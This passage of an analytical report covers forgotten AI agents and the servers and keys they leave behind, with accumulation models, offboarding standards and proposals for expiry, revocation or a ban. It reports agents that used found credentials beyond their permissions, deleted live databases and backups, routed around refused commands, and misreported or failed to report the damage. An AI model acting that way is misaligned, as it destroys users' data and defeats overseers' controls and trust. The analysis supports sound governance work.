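The average number of days is also easy to get wrong. Suppose that of the 100 new leftovers each day, 98 last one day and 2 last five years. The typical leftover is gone in a day, but the average lifetime is about 37 days, and the company would eventually have around 3,750 leftovers. About 97% of them would come from the two a day that somebody missed. A company that looked only at its typical cleanup time would think it had far fewer leftovers than it did.

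Little's law also describes a pile that has stopped growing. If the agents started work today, the pile would grow by 100 a day and level off at 18,000 after 180 days. If nobody ever removed anything, it would keep growing by 36,500 a year. If the number of tasks doubled every 180 days, the company would have only about 13,000 leftovers on the day it reached 100,000 tasks, because most of them would date from when it had fewer agents. That number would also double in the next 180 days.

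The 18,000 agent leftovers are not necessarily 440 times as dangerous as the 41 open accounts, because each account lets a former employee into the network, whereas most of the leftovers might be temporary files. But if only 1% of the leftovers included a working credential, there would be 180 working credentials, still more than the 41 accounts.

### Why agents could leave more behind

Ruth couldn't hire an assistant without the personnel office finding out, but an agent may be able to start sub-agents by itself. If the agent for each task starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more, each task involves 13 agents. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of leaving something behind, the expected number of leftovers rises from 18,000 to 234,000.

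Sub-agents can also hold permissions that no central system has on record. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes tokens that let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the original issuer. An agent can use these to give a sub-agent only the access it needs, but the issuer then has no list of the copies, and the paper calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". Under *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, withdrawing an agent's authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. That would work where each service checks whether the original authority still stands, but copying tokens offline is attractive because it avoids such checks.

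Removing leftovers probably takes longer when an agent's work crosses into other companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. An organisation can act on the whole system only if it controls every agent. Otherwise it may have to ask someone else to delete the leftover, and they may have no reason to do it quickly.

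There is less evidence that agents create lasting things unasked. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely set up scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to. But an agent may change something as a step towards what the user wanted and then not change it back. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports a large experiment in which agents were asked to raise the totals on Turkish customers' orders by 10%. One agent renamed the orders table and never restored the name. Every row was intact, but a program looking for the table would not have found it.

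Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents in the study that Pogorelec describes. An agent that starts again can leave more things behind, so we need to add this to the formula. Let λ be the number of new leftovers a day from ended tasks, W the average days until removal, and r the number of new leftovers that each existing one produces per day. The standing number, L, is then:

L = (λ + rL) × W, which gives L = λW ÷ (1 − rW)

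With λ still at 100 and W at 180, the total rises from 18,000 to about 22,000 if each leftover produces another every 1,000 days on average. If it does so every 200 days, the total is 180,000. At one every 180 days or faster, the total grows without limit, because each leftover produces at least one more, on average, before someone removes it.

Reid and colleagues consider agent populations that replicate as one kind of failure, but nobody seems to have observed replication among ordinary forgotten agents. Most leftovers, such as files and keys, don't produce new ones. Still, the formula gives another reason to remove leftovers quickly. If each lasted only one day and produced new ones at an average rate of one every 10 days, the total would rise by only 11%.

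### Why agents could leave less behind

Ruth probably couldn't list everything she set up in six years, but the software that runs an agent can record each server, key and scheduled job as the agent creates it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for managing many agents in which an agent's termination is followed by "garbage collection", programmers' term for automatically clearing away what a program no longer needs. Under this design, the system has to both end the agent's process and produce a record of its final state.

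With a complete record, finding leftovers mostly means listing everything the agent created, then crossing off what it has already deleted and what the user wanted to keep. The rest can be deleted. Many companies don't have such a record, though, and an agent that uses a person's login appears in the logs as that person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends tokens that identify both the agent and the person.

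Cleanup can also start without a manager. Another program can begin deleting temporary items a second after the agent's software signals that the task has finished. This suits a test server, but not the autumn sale website, which the shop still needs.

Access for software can also expire much sooner than access for people, because an agent can get new access for each task, while an employee whose account closed every night would spend part of each morning getting it reopened. If every leftover in the example expired after a day, the total would fall from 18,000 to 100. But if one in every hundred renewed itself and lasted for 180 days, the total would be 279, and 180 of those would be the long-lived ones.

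A time limit protects less well against fast software. In an hour, a person might approve 50 refunds, while an agent making ten requests a second could approve 36,000. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* therefore suggests limiting the number of operations as well. A token that allowed 50 refunds would limit the agent to 50 even if the administrator took all day to revoke the token.

### Are these old problems or new ones?

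Some writers take the comparison with staff further and think agents have no access problems of their own. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks. Centric Consulting's *AI Agents Aren't Creating Security Problems. They're Revealing Them* gives examples: companies copy one employee's permissions to the next, leave old access in place when people change jobs, and share files "temporarily" without reviewing that access later. These mistakes may do little harm while nobody knows where to look, but an agent can find a badly protected file in seconds.

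An accident in April 2026 fits this view. According to Kaya and colleagues, a coding agent at PocketOS was working in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live database. The token had far more access than it needed, and anyone who found it could have done the same.

Their experiment shows that an agent may use a credential someone has left behind. The researchers gave agents restricted accounts and put an administrator's password in a database table. The agents came across the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it successfully in 24. In 18 of those 24, the agent was trying to make a change that the user had requested but its own account did not allow. An employee in the same position would probably have asked for permission.

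*Identity Management for Agentic AI* takes the opposite view, calling the removal of agents a "fundamentally distinct and more critical challenge". Employees' accounts change slowly, and one office usually manages them. Ordinary programs tend to stay within a predictable scope. Agents act quickly, work across company boundaries and pass their authority on to sub-agents, so failing to remove one compromised agent can affect a whole chain of them.

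*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that withdrawing any AI system should be a separate stage of governance, because much of the system's influence remains after the shutdown. Its main example is a Dutch government system that flagged childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Shutting the system down did not repair the damage, and in 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The system wasn't an agent, so the case isn't evidence on whether agents are harder to remove than other software. But it shows a kind of leftover that the formula above omits, such as a false accusation that stays in someone's file after an administrator has deleted every account and server.

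If agents only inherited old problems, fixing people's and programs' access should prevent most of the harm. Kaya and colleagues' experiment partly tests this by comparing default accounts with restricted ones, most of them set up according to the database makers' guidance. On Valkey, an in-memory database, agents permanently lost original records in 11% of trials with the default account and in none with the restricted one. On PostgreSQL, a widely used conventional database, the rate was 4.9% with either account. With the restricted PostgreSQL account, agents couldn't delete a whole table but could still delete its rows.

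Both views are partly right, and they are mostly about different things. Old weaknesses determine how much damage each leftover can do, as with the PocketOS token. Agents change how many leftovers there are and how hard they are to trace. In the example above, a company with perfect employee offboarding would still have 18,000 leftovers, because none of them came from an employee leaving.

### What happens when agents do the cleaning?

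An agent could do much of the cleanup that people neglect. The administrator who was afraid to touch Ruth's service account would need an afternoon to search the logs and find out who uses it. An agent could search the logs for thousands of accounts, read the programs that mention each one, and write to the likely owners. Nobody seems to have published a large trial of this, and the existing tests mostly measure what agents delete by mistake.

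Kaya and colleagues tested agents on a made-up online shop, using nine kinds of database. In one task, they told the agent to "tidy up" the live data by removing everything except five named sets of records, which did not include a full backup of the orders. On three of the databases, the agents lost protected rows in 81% to 83% of trials, usually because they deleted the backup.

The agents were following the instruction literally, and the original orders usually survived. A human contractor might have done the same, but the study has no human group for comparison. The trap is realistic, though, because a backup looks just like a leftover when no program reads it and it takes up a lot of space. In another task, the agents were told that the disk was 95% full, and they often deleted the backup there too.

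Whether the loss was permanent depended heavily on the database. Cassandra automatically saves a copy before anyone empties or deletes a table, which made the loss reversible in 82 of the 83 trials where agents destroyed protected rows. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default, which helps only if somebody notices quickly. In a separate test with scripted mistakes on four other databases, the minimum backup recommended by the databases' makers was enough to restore every lost row.

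Blocking the most destructive commands didn't always stop agents from deleting data. In the full-disk task, the restricted accounts couldn't empty or delete a table. After the database refused one of these commands, the agent deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. The agents' reports were also unreliable. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns before writing one.

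The agents in this experiment used small models that can run on a laptop, so their error rates may not apply to the products most companies buy. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such products: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. In one scenario, "Cleanup Orphaned Environments", a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the live system's credentials. In the paper's example, three of the four products deleted the credentials.

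Claude Code never took an unauthorised action when the request stated what it was allowed to touch, but it took at least one in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement and changed nothing else. The researchers designed these scenarios to expose careless agents, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower. But a person who wants help with old files usually can't say exactly which ones are safe to delete, because finding that out is most of the work.

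The software around the model mattered even more. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, went beyond its instructions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The other three products did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products.

However, asking takes people's time. If an agent asked about each of the 100 new leftovers a day in our example, and each answer took two minutes, someone would spend more than three hours a day answering and might start approving requests without thinking about them.

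### When agents have deleted live data

Besides the accident at PocketOS, Kaya and colleagues describe two in which an agent deleted a live database. In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted his during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that he couldn't undo the deletion, but Replit's restore function brought the data back. In February 2026, an agent was moving systems for DataTalks.Club when it ran a command that deletes everything on a list of resources. The list was out of date, and the agent deleted the live database along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff had another copy, and the data came back a day later.

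At PocketOS, the deleted storage also contained the company's backups, but the hosting provider recovered the data from separate backups it had kept. In all three cases, the data survived because a copy existed somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

Other companies have been less lucky and lost data. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an agent using Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, October 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server, and the deletion erased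 months of work.

Agents can also do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an accident that a developer blamed on Claude Code. At about 466 files a second, even someone watching the screen could have lost thousands before pressing stop.

Several groups have collected such cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 cases involving files, including both incidents and demonstrated attacks. Agents deleted something in 39% of them, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells security products. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records, including attacks that researchers only demonstrated. We can't add these numbers because the collections overlap, and we can't turn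 them into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks went well. Many of the agents were building or moving something when the accident happened, so the cases also don't measure how well agents clean up when asked.

We can estimate how accurate a cleaning agent would need to be by returning to the shop's unlabeled server. Deleting it saves $1,200 a year if nobody needs it and costs $10,000 if somebody does. Across many such servers, the agent breaks even when the share of deleted servers that somebody needed is:

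1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 10,000) = 10.7%

Now suppose the agent switches each server off for a month before deleting it, and anyone who needs one complains in time. The saving falls to $1,100, but a mistake costs only $500, so the break-even share rises to 1,100 ÷ 1,600, or about 69%. No company should want an agent that is wrong that often, but the calculation suggests that making deletions reversible would help more than making the agent somewhat more accurate.

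### Predictions that could turn out wrong

The most direct test of the accumulation model would compare two agent platforms of similar age, which nobody has measured yet. On one, an agent's access ends after 90 days unless a named person confirms that it is still needed. On the other, access continues until somebody removes it. If the model is useful, the share of enabled agents that have not run for 180 days should, after a year, be less than half as large on the platform with expiry. That share was 44% in the study Pogorelec describes. If this is typical without expiry, the platform with expiry should have less than 22%.

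The prediction would fail if the two shares were similar, which could happen if owners confirmed everything without checking. A platform that switches off agents for being idle wouldn't be a fair test, because its share would be close to zero by definition.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) reports that more than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but only about 91,000, fewer than one in eight, were active during a three-week study. This hints that many agent accounts will sit idle when creating one costs almost nothing. However, some of the agents may have become active later, and an idle account on a social network may not have access to anything important.

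The thresholds in the table are judgements, chosen so that a study could clearly miss them.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A company's number of leftovers follows its number of agent tasks more closely than its number of employees | The number of employees predicts leftovers equally well or better |
| Tasks that involve another company's agents leave something behind at least twice as often as tasks that don't | The rates differ by less than a factor of two |
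| Where software deletes temporary items at the end of each task, most leftovers found six months later are things the user asked for, such as websites | Most are temporary items, such as test servers |
| On any given day, most leftovers are more than 90 days old, even where most new ones disappear within a week | Most are less than 90 days old |
| With the newest models, products that ask before deleting still make less than half as many unauthorised deletions as products that don't | Better models close the gap |

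Comparing companies could also help settle whether agents only inherit old problems. For each company, an auditor would measure the share of departed employees whose accounts stay open and the number of leftovers per 1,000 agent tasks. If agents only inherit old problems, the quarter of companies best at closing departed employees' accounts should have less than half as many agent leftovers per 1,000 tasks as the worst quarter. The difference seems likely to be smaller, because administrators can learn from personnel records that an employee has left, but not that an agent has finished with a server.

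## Would the rules for departing staff work for AI agents?

The furniture shop takes card payments, so it already has to follow the card companies' security rules, which cover departing staff. Many other organisations follow similar government or industry rules. The best-known rules apply when a person's employment ends, which never happens to an AI agent, but some lesser-known ones suit agents quite well.

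### What the existing rules require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is the US government standards agency's catalogue of security measures, which federal agencies use to build their own policies. When someone leaves, the organisation must disable their access, revoke their credentials, hold an exit interview and keep its own access to the information they controlled. A broader rule requires someone to tell an account's manager when a user leaves or changes role, or when the account is no longer needed. An update in August 2025 changed neither rule.

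NIST lets each organisation set its own deadlines, and they vary widely. At its lowest security level, FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, gives providers four hours to disable a leaver's access, according to Cloudaware's *PS-4 Personnel Termination (L)(M)(H)*. *PS-4 Personnel Termination* from TAMU-CC, a university in Texas, allows 72 hours, which is 18 times as long under the same NIST rule. TAMU-CC's *AC-2(3) Account Management* lets an account go unused for 180 days.

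The furniture shop has less freedom because it handles card data. PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires such companies to revoke a leaver's access immediately, disable inactive user accounts within 90 days of their last use, and have managers review everyone's access at least every six months, partly to catch leavers' accounts that were missed. But the assessor tests for immediate revocation by comparing a list of leavers with the accounts open at the time of the assessment, so the shop would pass even if Ruth's login had stayed open for three weeks and closed the day before the assessor arrived.

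The Center for Internet Security, or CIS, is a non-profit whose recommendations many companies follow voluntarily. It sets a 45-day limit for unused accounts, "where supported" by the system.

| Rules | Deadline when someone leaves | Limit for unused accounts | Accounts used by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses | The account rule covers them; the leaver rule starts only when a person's employment ends |
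| FedRAMP | Four hours at the lowest level | – | The cloud provider chooses a time limit, and officials approve it |
| Payment cards | Immediately | 90 days | The company decides how often to review them |
| CIS, on accounts | – | 45 days | Each needs an owner, a purpose and a review every quarter |

The FedRAMP entry on software accounts comes from ATO Pathways' *AC-2.3*. Both FedRAMP and the payment-card standard set a fixed deadline for people but let the company choose one for software. CIS is stricter about service accounts and scores a company zero if its last review was more than three months ago. USCIS would have failed, since three-quarters of its tested service accounts had gone over a year without a review. But CIS doesn't apply the full service-account rule to organisations in its most basic group, which would probably include a small furniture shop.

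### Applying the rules to the autumn sale

Suppose nobody has thought about Malcolm's agent since the autumn sale ended. NIST's rule for departing staff doesn't apply, because the agent was never employed. If Malcolm leaves, the rule requires the shop to close his login and revoke his credentials. That would stop the agent only if it relied on them.

Malcolm could ask the agent to list everything it set up, as a rough equivalent of an exit interview. He should check the list against the system's records, because agents in the database experiment by Kaya and colleagues often left no usable account of the damage they had done.

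A limit on inactivity would help more. In the study that Pogorelec describes, 44% of enabled agents hadn't run for 180 days, which is twice the payment-card limit and four times the CIS limit. If those companies had applied either limit to their agents, they would have switched off nearly all of these. It is less clear whether the payment-card rule already requires this, because it refers to "user accounts", although a note in the same chapter extends most of the chapter's requirements to accounts used by software.

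An inactivity limit wouldn't catch an agent that still produces a daily sales report for nobody. Another NIST rule might, as it requires organisations to disable accounts that are "no longer associated with a user or individual". According to CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts*, it is in the sets of rules for moderate- and high-risk systems. Read literally, though, the rule would also have shut down Ruth's service account on her last day, and the finance team would have lost a report it needs. The rule works better if the organisation first has a few days to find a new owner.

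The rules for temporary accounts and outside contractors suit agents best. NIST's catalogue includes a measure for automatically removing or disabling temporary accounts after a set time, "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". The PCI Security Standards Council requires companies to enable outside suppliers' remote-access accounts only while they need them, and suggests start and stop dates that match the supplier's contract. If Malcolm had treated the agent as a contractor hired for the autumn sale, its access would have had an end date from the first day, and removing it wouldn't have depended on someone noticing that the sale was over.

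Even so, these are rules about accounts. The shop could follow all of them perfectly and still pay for the agent's two servers.

### What happens when an organisation breaks the rules

Organizations have faced penalties under US health-privacy law for leaving former employees' access open. HHS's *Colorado hospital failed to terminate former employee’s access* announces a settlement with Pagosa Springs Medical Center, a hospital with more than 175 employees. Someone had complained that a former employee could still open the hospital's online scheduling calendar from outside. The calendar held information about 557 patients, according to TeachPrivacy, and the hospital also lacked a required agreement with Google, the calendar's supplier. The hospital paid $111,400 and accepted two years of corrective measures. *Pagosa Springs Medical Center pays $111,400 to settle OCR charges*, by the blogger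 Dissent (2018), points out that the investigation began in 2013, so it took about five years to reach a settlement.

The health department in New Haven, Connecticut, dismissed an employee in July 2016. Eight days later she came back, signed in to her old computer with her old password and copied the records of 498 patients to a USB drive, including their test results for sexually transmitted diseases (HHS, 2020). She had also shared her login with an intern, who kept using it after she left. The department reported the breach in January 2017 and settled almost four years later for $202,400, according to HHS's *City Health Department failed to terminate former employee’s access*.

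An eight-day delay is not unusual. About one in six people who left USCIS still had access after three weeks, and no penalty of this kind followed. New Haven paid because somebody took the records and the city reported it, and the Colorado case began with a complaint, so neither case started with an official looking for open accounts. The penalties also covered other failings, including New Haven's lack of a proper risk analysis, so we can't treat them as the penalty for one open account.

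The intern's case is closest to an agent's, because an agent running on Ruth's login after she leaves would keep the account active in the same way.

Government agencies face a different kind of pressure, because an inspector general can recommend changes but doesn't fine anyone. DHS OIG made six recommendations in its audit of Homeland Security's identity cards, and the federal audit database lists all six as open. An agency may have done much of the work on an open recommendation without yet proving it to the auditors. The first recommendation would require managers to report departures within a specific time. Homeland Security had an 18-hour deadline for revoking cards, but it was of little use because managers had no deadline for reporting departures.

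### Guidance written for agents

Official bodies have begun to write rules for agents, and several start by asking who is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* surveys some of these rules. Singapore's framework for agentic AI divides responsibility among people inside and outside the organisation that uses an agent. US federal agencies must appoint a chief AI officer and publish an inventory of how they use AI. A Vietnamese law in force since March 2026 requires organisations that use AI to explain their risk controls on request.

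An inventory makes it easier to find an agent whose owner has left, but it doesn't switch the agent off. The US requirement covers uses of AI rather than individual agents, so one entry for "customer service" could represent one agent or hundreds.

CIS has adapted its own recommendations for agents in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026). The guide is based on the view that companies must reinterpret the existing controls to apply them to agents, because agents work across accounts, data stores and outside services. CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* compares agents to "digital employees". The comparison is useful for deciding what an agent may do, but less useful for deciding when its access should end, because companies normally hire employees without setting a last day. CIS wrote the guidance with two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, which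 bring practical knowledge but also have something to sell.

Guidance for one company is of limited use when its agents deal with other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk and find that nobody can act on some of them. They leave policy recommendations to others.

### Expiry dates and legal revocation

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, proposed in 2024 that agents should expire. A forgotten agent would then stop without anyone having to find it. That is a large advantage over rules that depend on an inventory, since the agents most likely to be forgotten are probably also the most likely to be missing from the inventory. The proposal has the same weaknesses as expiry for website certificates, and the agent's servers would need their own end dates.

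Expiry leaves a legal problem open, because a business that withdraws an agent's authority may still be bound by what the agent does next. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal from November 2026, explains that under common law, someone who has presented an agent as acting for them stays bound to anyone who deals with it in good faith without knowing that its authority has ended. The rule comes from cases about human agents. If it applies to software, the furniture shop might have to pay for the $2,000 advert because nobody told the advertising company at 5 p.m. that Malcolm had stopped the agent.

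The proposed remedy, AULA, combines contracts with software. It would cancel the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents, and send a notice to each company that had accepted one of those credentials. The contract could make this count as legal notice from a recorded time. If the advertising company confirmed the advert a minute later, the record would show that it did so after the notice, and the contract would determine who pays. A company that never received the notice would stop accepting the credential when it expired, so the expiry date limits how long the shop is exposed.

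When stopping an agent suddenly would be expensive, the proposal lets a business reduce the agent's permissions instead, or give notice before stopping it. The proposal also covers agents that copy themselves without permission. Participating companies would refuse to deal with such a copy because it would have no valid credential, but it could keep running and deal with anyone outside the scheme.

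The scheme is still a design, and its detailed technical specification is unfinished. A notice would bind companies that had agreed to it by contract, but it would bind others only if legislation required it. The scheme also needs a register of agents and wide participation before it would protect a small shop that buys adverts from dozens of suppliers.

### Would most organisations break a ban on unsupervised agents?

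Some proposals would prohibit AI systems from running without human supervision, and the narrowest of these apply to weapons. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a treaty to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and can't comply with humanitarian law. The treaty would cover a fairly small number of systems, most of them held by armed forces. A general ban on unsupervised AI systems would also cover agents like the one Malcolm forgot after the autumn sale.

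We can estimate how many organisations would break such a ban if every forgotten agent counted as a violation. Suppose an organisation finishes with n agents in a year and fails to switch off a share m of them. If each failure is independent, the chance of at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

| Share of agents missed | 10 agents a year | 100 agents a year | 1,000 agents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
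| 33%, as for USCIS accounts after one day | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 12.5%, close to the share of ICE accounts still open after six weeks | 74% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An organisation that retires 100 agents a year would need to miss fewer than one in 1,000 to have a 90% chance of staying within the law. None of the audited agencies came close to that rate with employees' accounts.

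The table probably overstates the share of organisations in breach, because failures cluster. A company with a good system may miss almost no agents while a careless one misses half, but the careless one counts as only one organisation in breach however many it forgets. Agents may also be easier or harder to switch off than employees' accounts.

Survey evidence supports the same conclusion as the calculation. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey, 82% of enterprises had found an agent they hadn't known about. Some of those agents presumably had an owner whom the security team had never met, so not all of them would count as unsupervised.

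Much also depends on what "unsupervised" means. If a person has to watch every action, Malcolm breaks the law when his agent copies the orders at 2 a.m. with nobody watching. If a person only has to be responsible for the agent, one that nobody has looked at for a year is legal as long as Malcolm is listed on a form as the person responsible. An idle agent that an outsider could start through a webhook is also a hard case, because it isn't running until somebody sends the request.

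### A ban or a set of duties?

A legislature could instead require organisations to name an owner for each agent, give it an end date, and prove that they have removed what it created. These duties would catch different leftovers than a ban would.

| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unsupervised running | Any forgotten agent that somebody finds, whatever the reason | Agents nobody finds, and servers or keys that remain after an agent stops | Disputes over what counts as supervision, and penalties for honest mistakes |
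| Name an owner | Agents that never had an owner, or whose owner has left | Agents whose owner knows nothing about them | Handing agents over when people leave |
| Set an end date | Forgotten agents, including ones missing from every list | Agents that renew themselves | Interruptions when somebody misses a renewal |
| Prove removal | Servers, keys and scheduled jobs that outlast the agent | Anything missing from the agent's records, and work passed to other companies | Keeping complete records and checking them |

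The ban is simple to state, and it leaves each organisation free to find the cheapest way to comply. But it deters only organisations that expect to be caught. Suppose a forgotten agent led to the same penalty as New Haven's, $202,400, but officials found only one in 10,000. The average penalty per forgotten agent would be about $20, which is less than it costs to have someone spend an hour looking for one.

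An inspector can check whether the duties are being met before anything goes wrong. She could choose 50 agents from a company's systems and ask for each one's owner and end date, the way USCIS auditors checked service accounts. She would have to choose from the systems themselves, because the company's list wouldn't include agents it had forgotten. The duties can also become a formality, for example if Malcolm becomes the owner of 200 agents.

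Of the three, an end date probably offers the most protection for the least effort, because it works even when the owner forgets it. Proof of removal takes the most effort, but it is the only one that deals with the servers. A company could limit it to items that cost money or give access to something important.

None of these rules works when the owner no longer exists. If the furniture shop went bankrupt while its agent was running on a prepaid cloud account, there would be nobody left to fine or to fill in a form. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that government departments refuse to deal with any agent that isn't registered to an identifiable person or organisation, such as one whose owner has dissolved. Such an agent might keep running, but it couldn't apply for anything or access a government system. If the cloud account also had an end date, the agent would eventually stop.

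### Is common failure a reason for stricter rules?

Supporters of a ban could accept all these figures and draw the opposite conclusion. The audited agencies' missed deadlines show what happens when breaking the rules has weak consequences. The managers in Koomey and Taylor's study got rid of most of their unused servers within a year of seeing the figures, so organisations may be able to do much better than they usually do.

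There is also an economic argument for strictness. A forgotten agent can harm people who had no say in how the company managed it, such as a customer whose card number goes to a stranger. If the company doesn't pay for that harm, it will spend too little on preventing it. Strict liability, which makes the company pay even if it was careful, would correct this without inspectors having to check paperwork. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all unless they can manage and insure the risk. People who think companies are adopting agents too quickly might see this as a benefit.

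More seriously, a strict ban can discourage companies from searching for forgotten agents. A company that searches will probably find some, and each one is evidence against it, but if it never looks, it can honestly say that it knows of none. A legislature could reduce this problem by waiving the penalty for forgotten agents that a company finds itself and removes within, say, 30 days, while keeping the full penalty for those that somebody else finds.

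The argument for a ban is strongest where a single forgotten agent could do great harm, such as one that can control a power station or copy itself to other computers. There should be few enough of these for officials to license and inspect each one, and the potential harm would justify a high cost per agent. For the thousands of agents that copy orders and answer customers, end dates and named owners would probably remove more leftovers than a ban for the same money.

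Agents would be hard to sort into these two groups by what their owners intend them to do. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was only working in a test environment. A workable law would have to classify agents by what they can access. Organisations often don't know what even their own accounts can access, as the auditors found at CBP.
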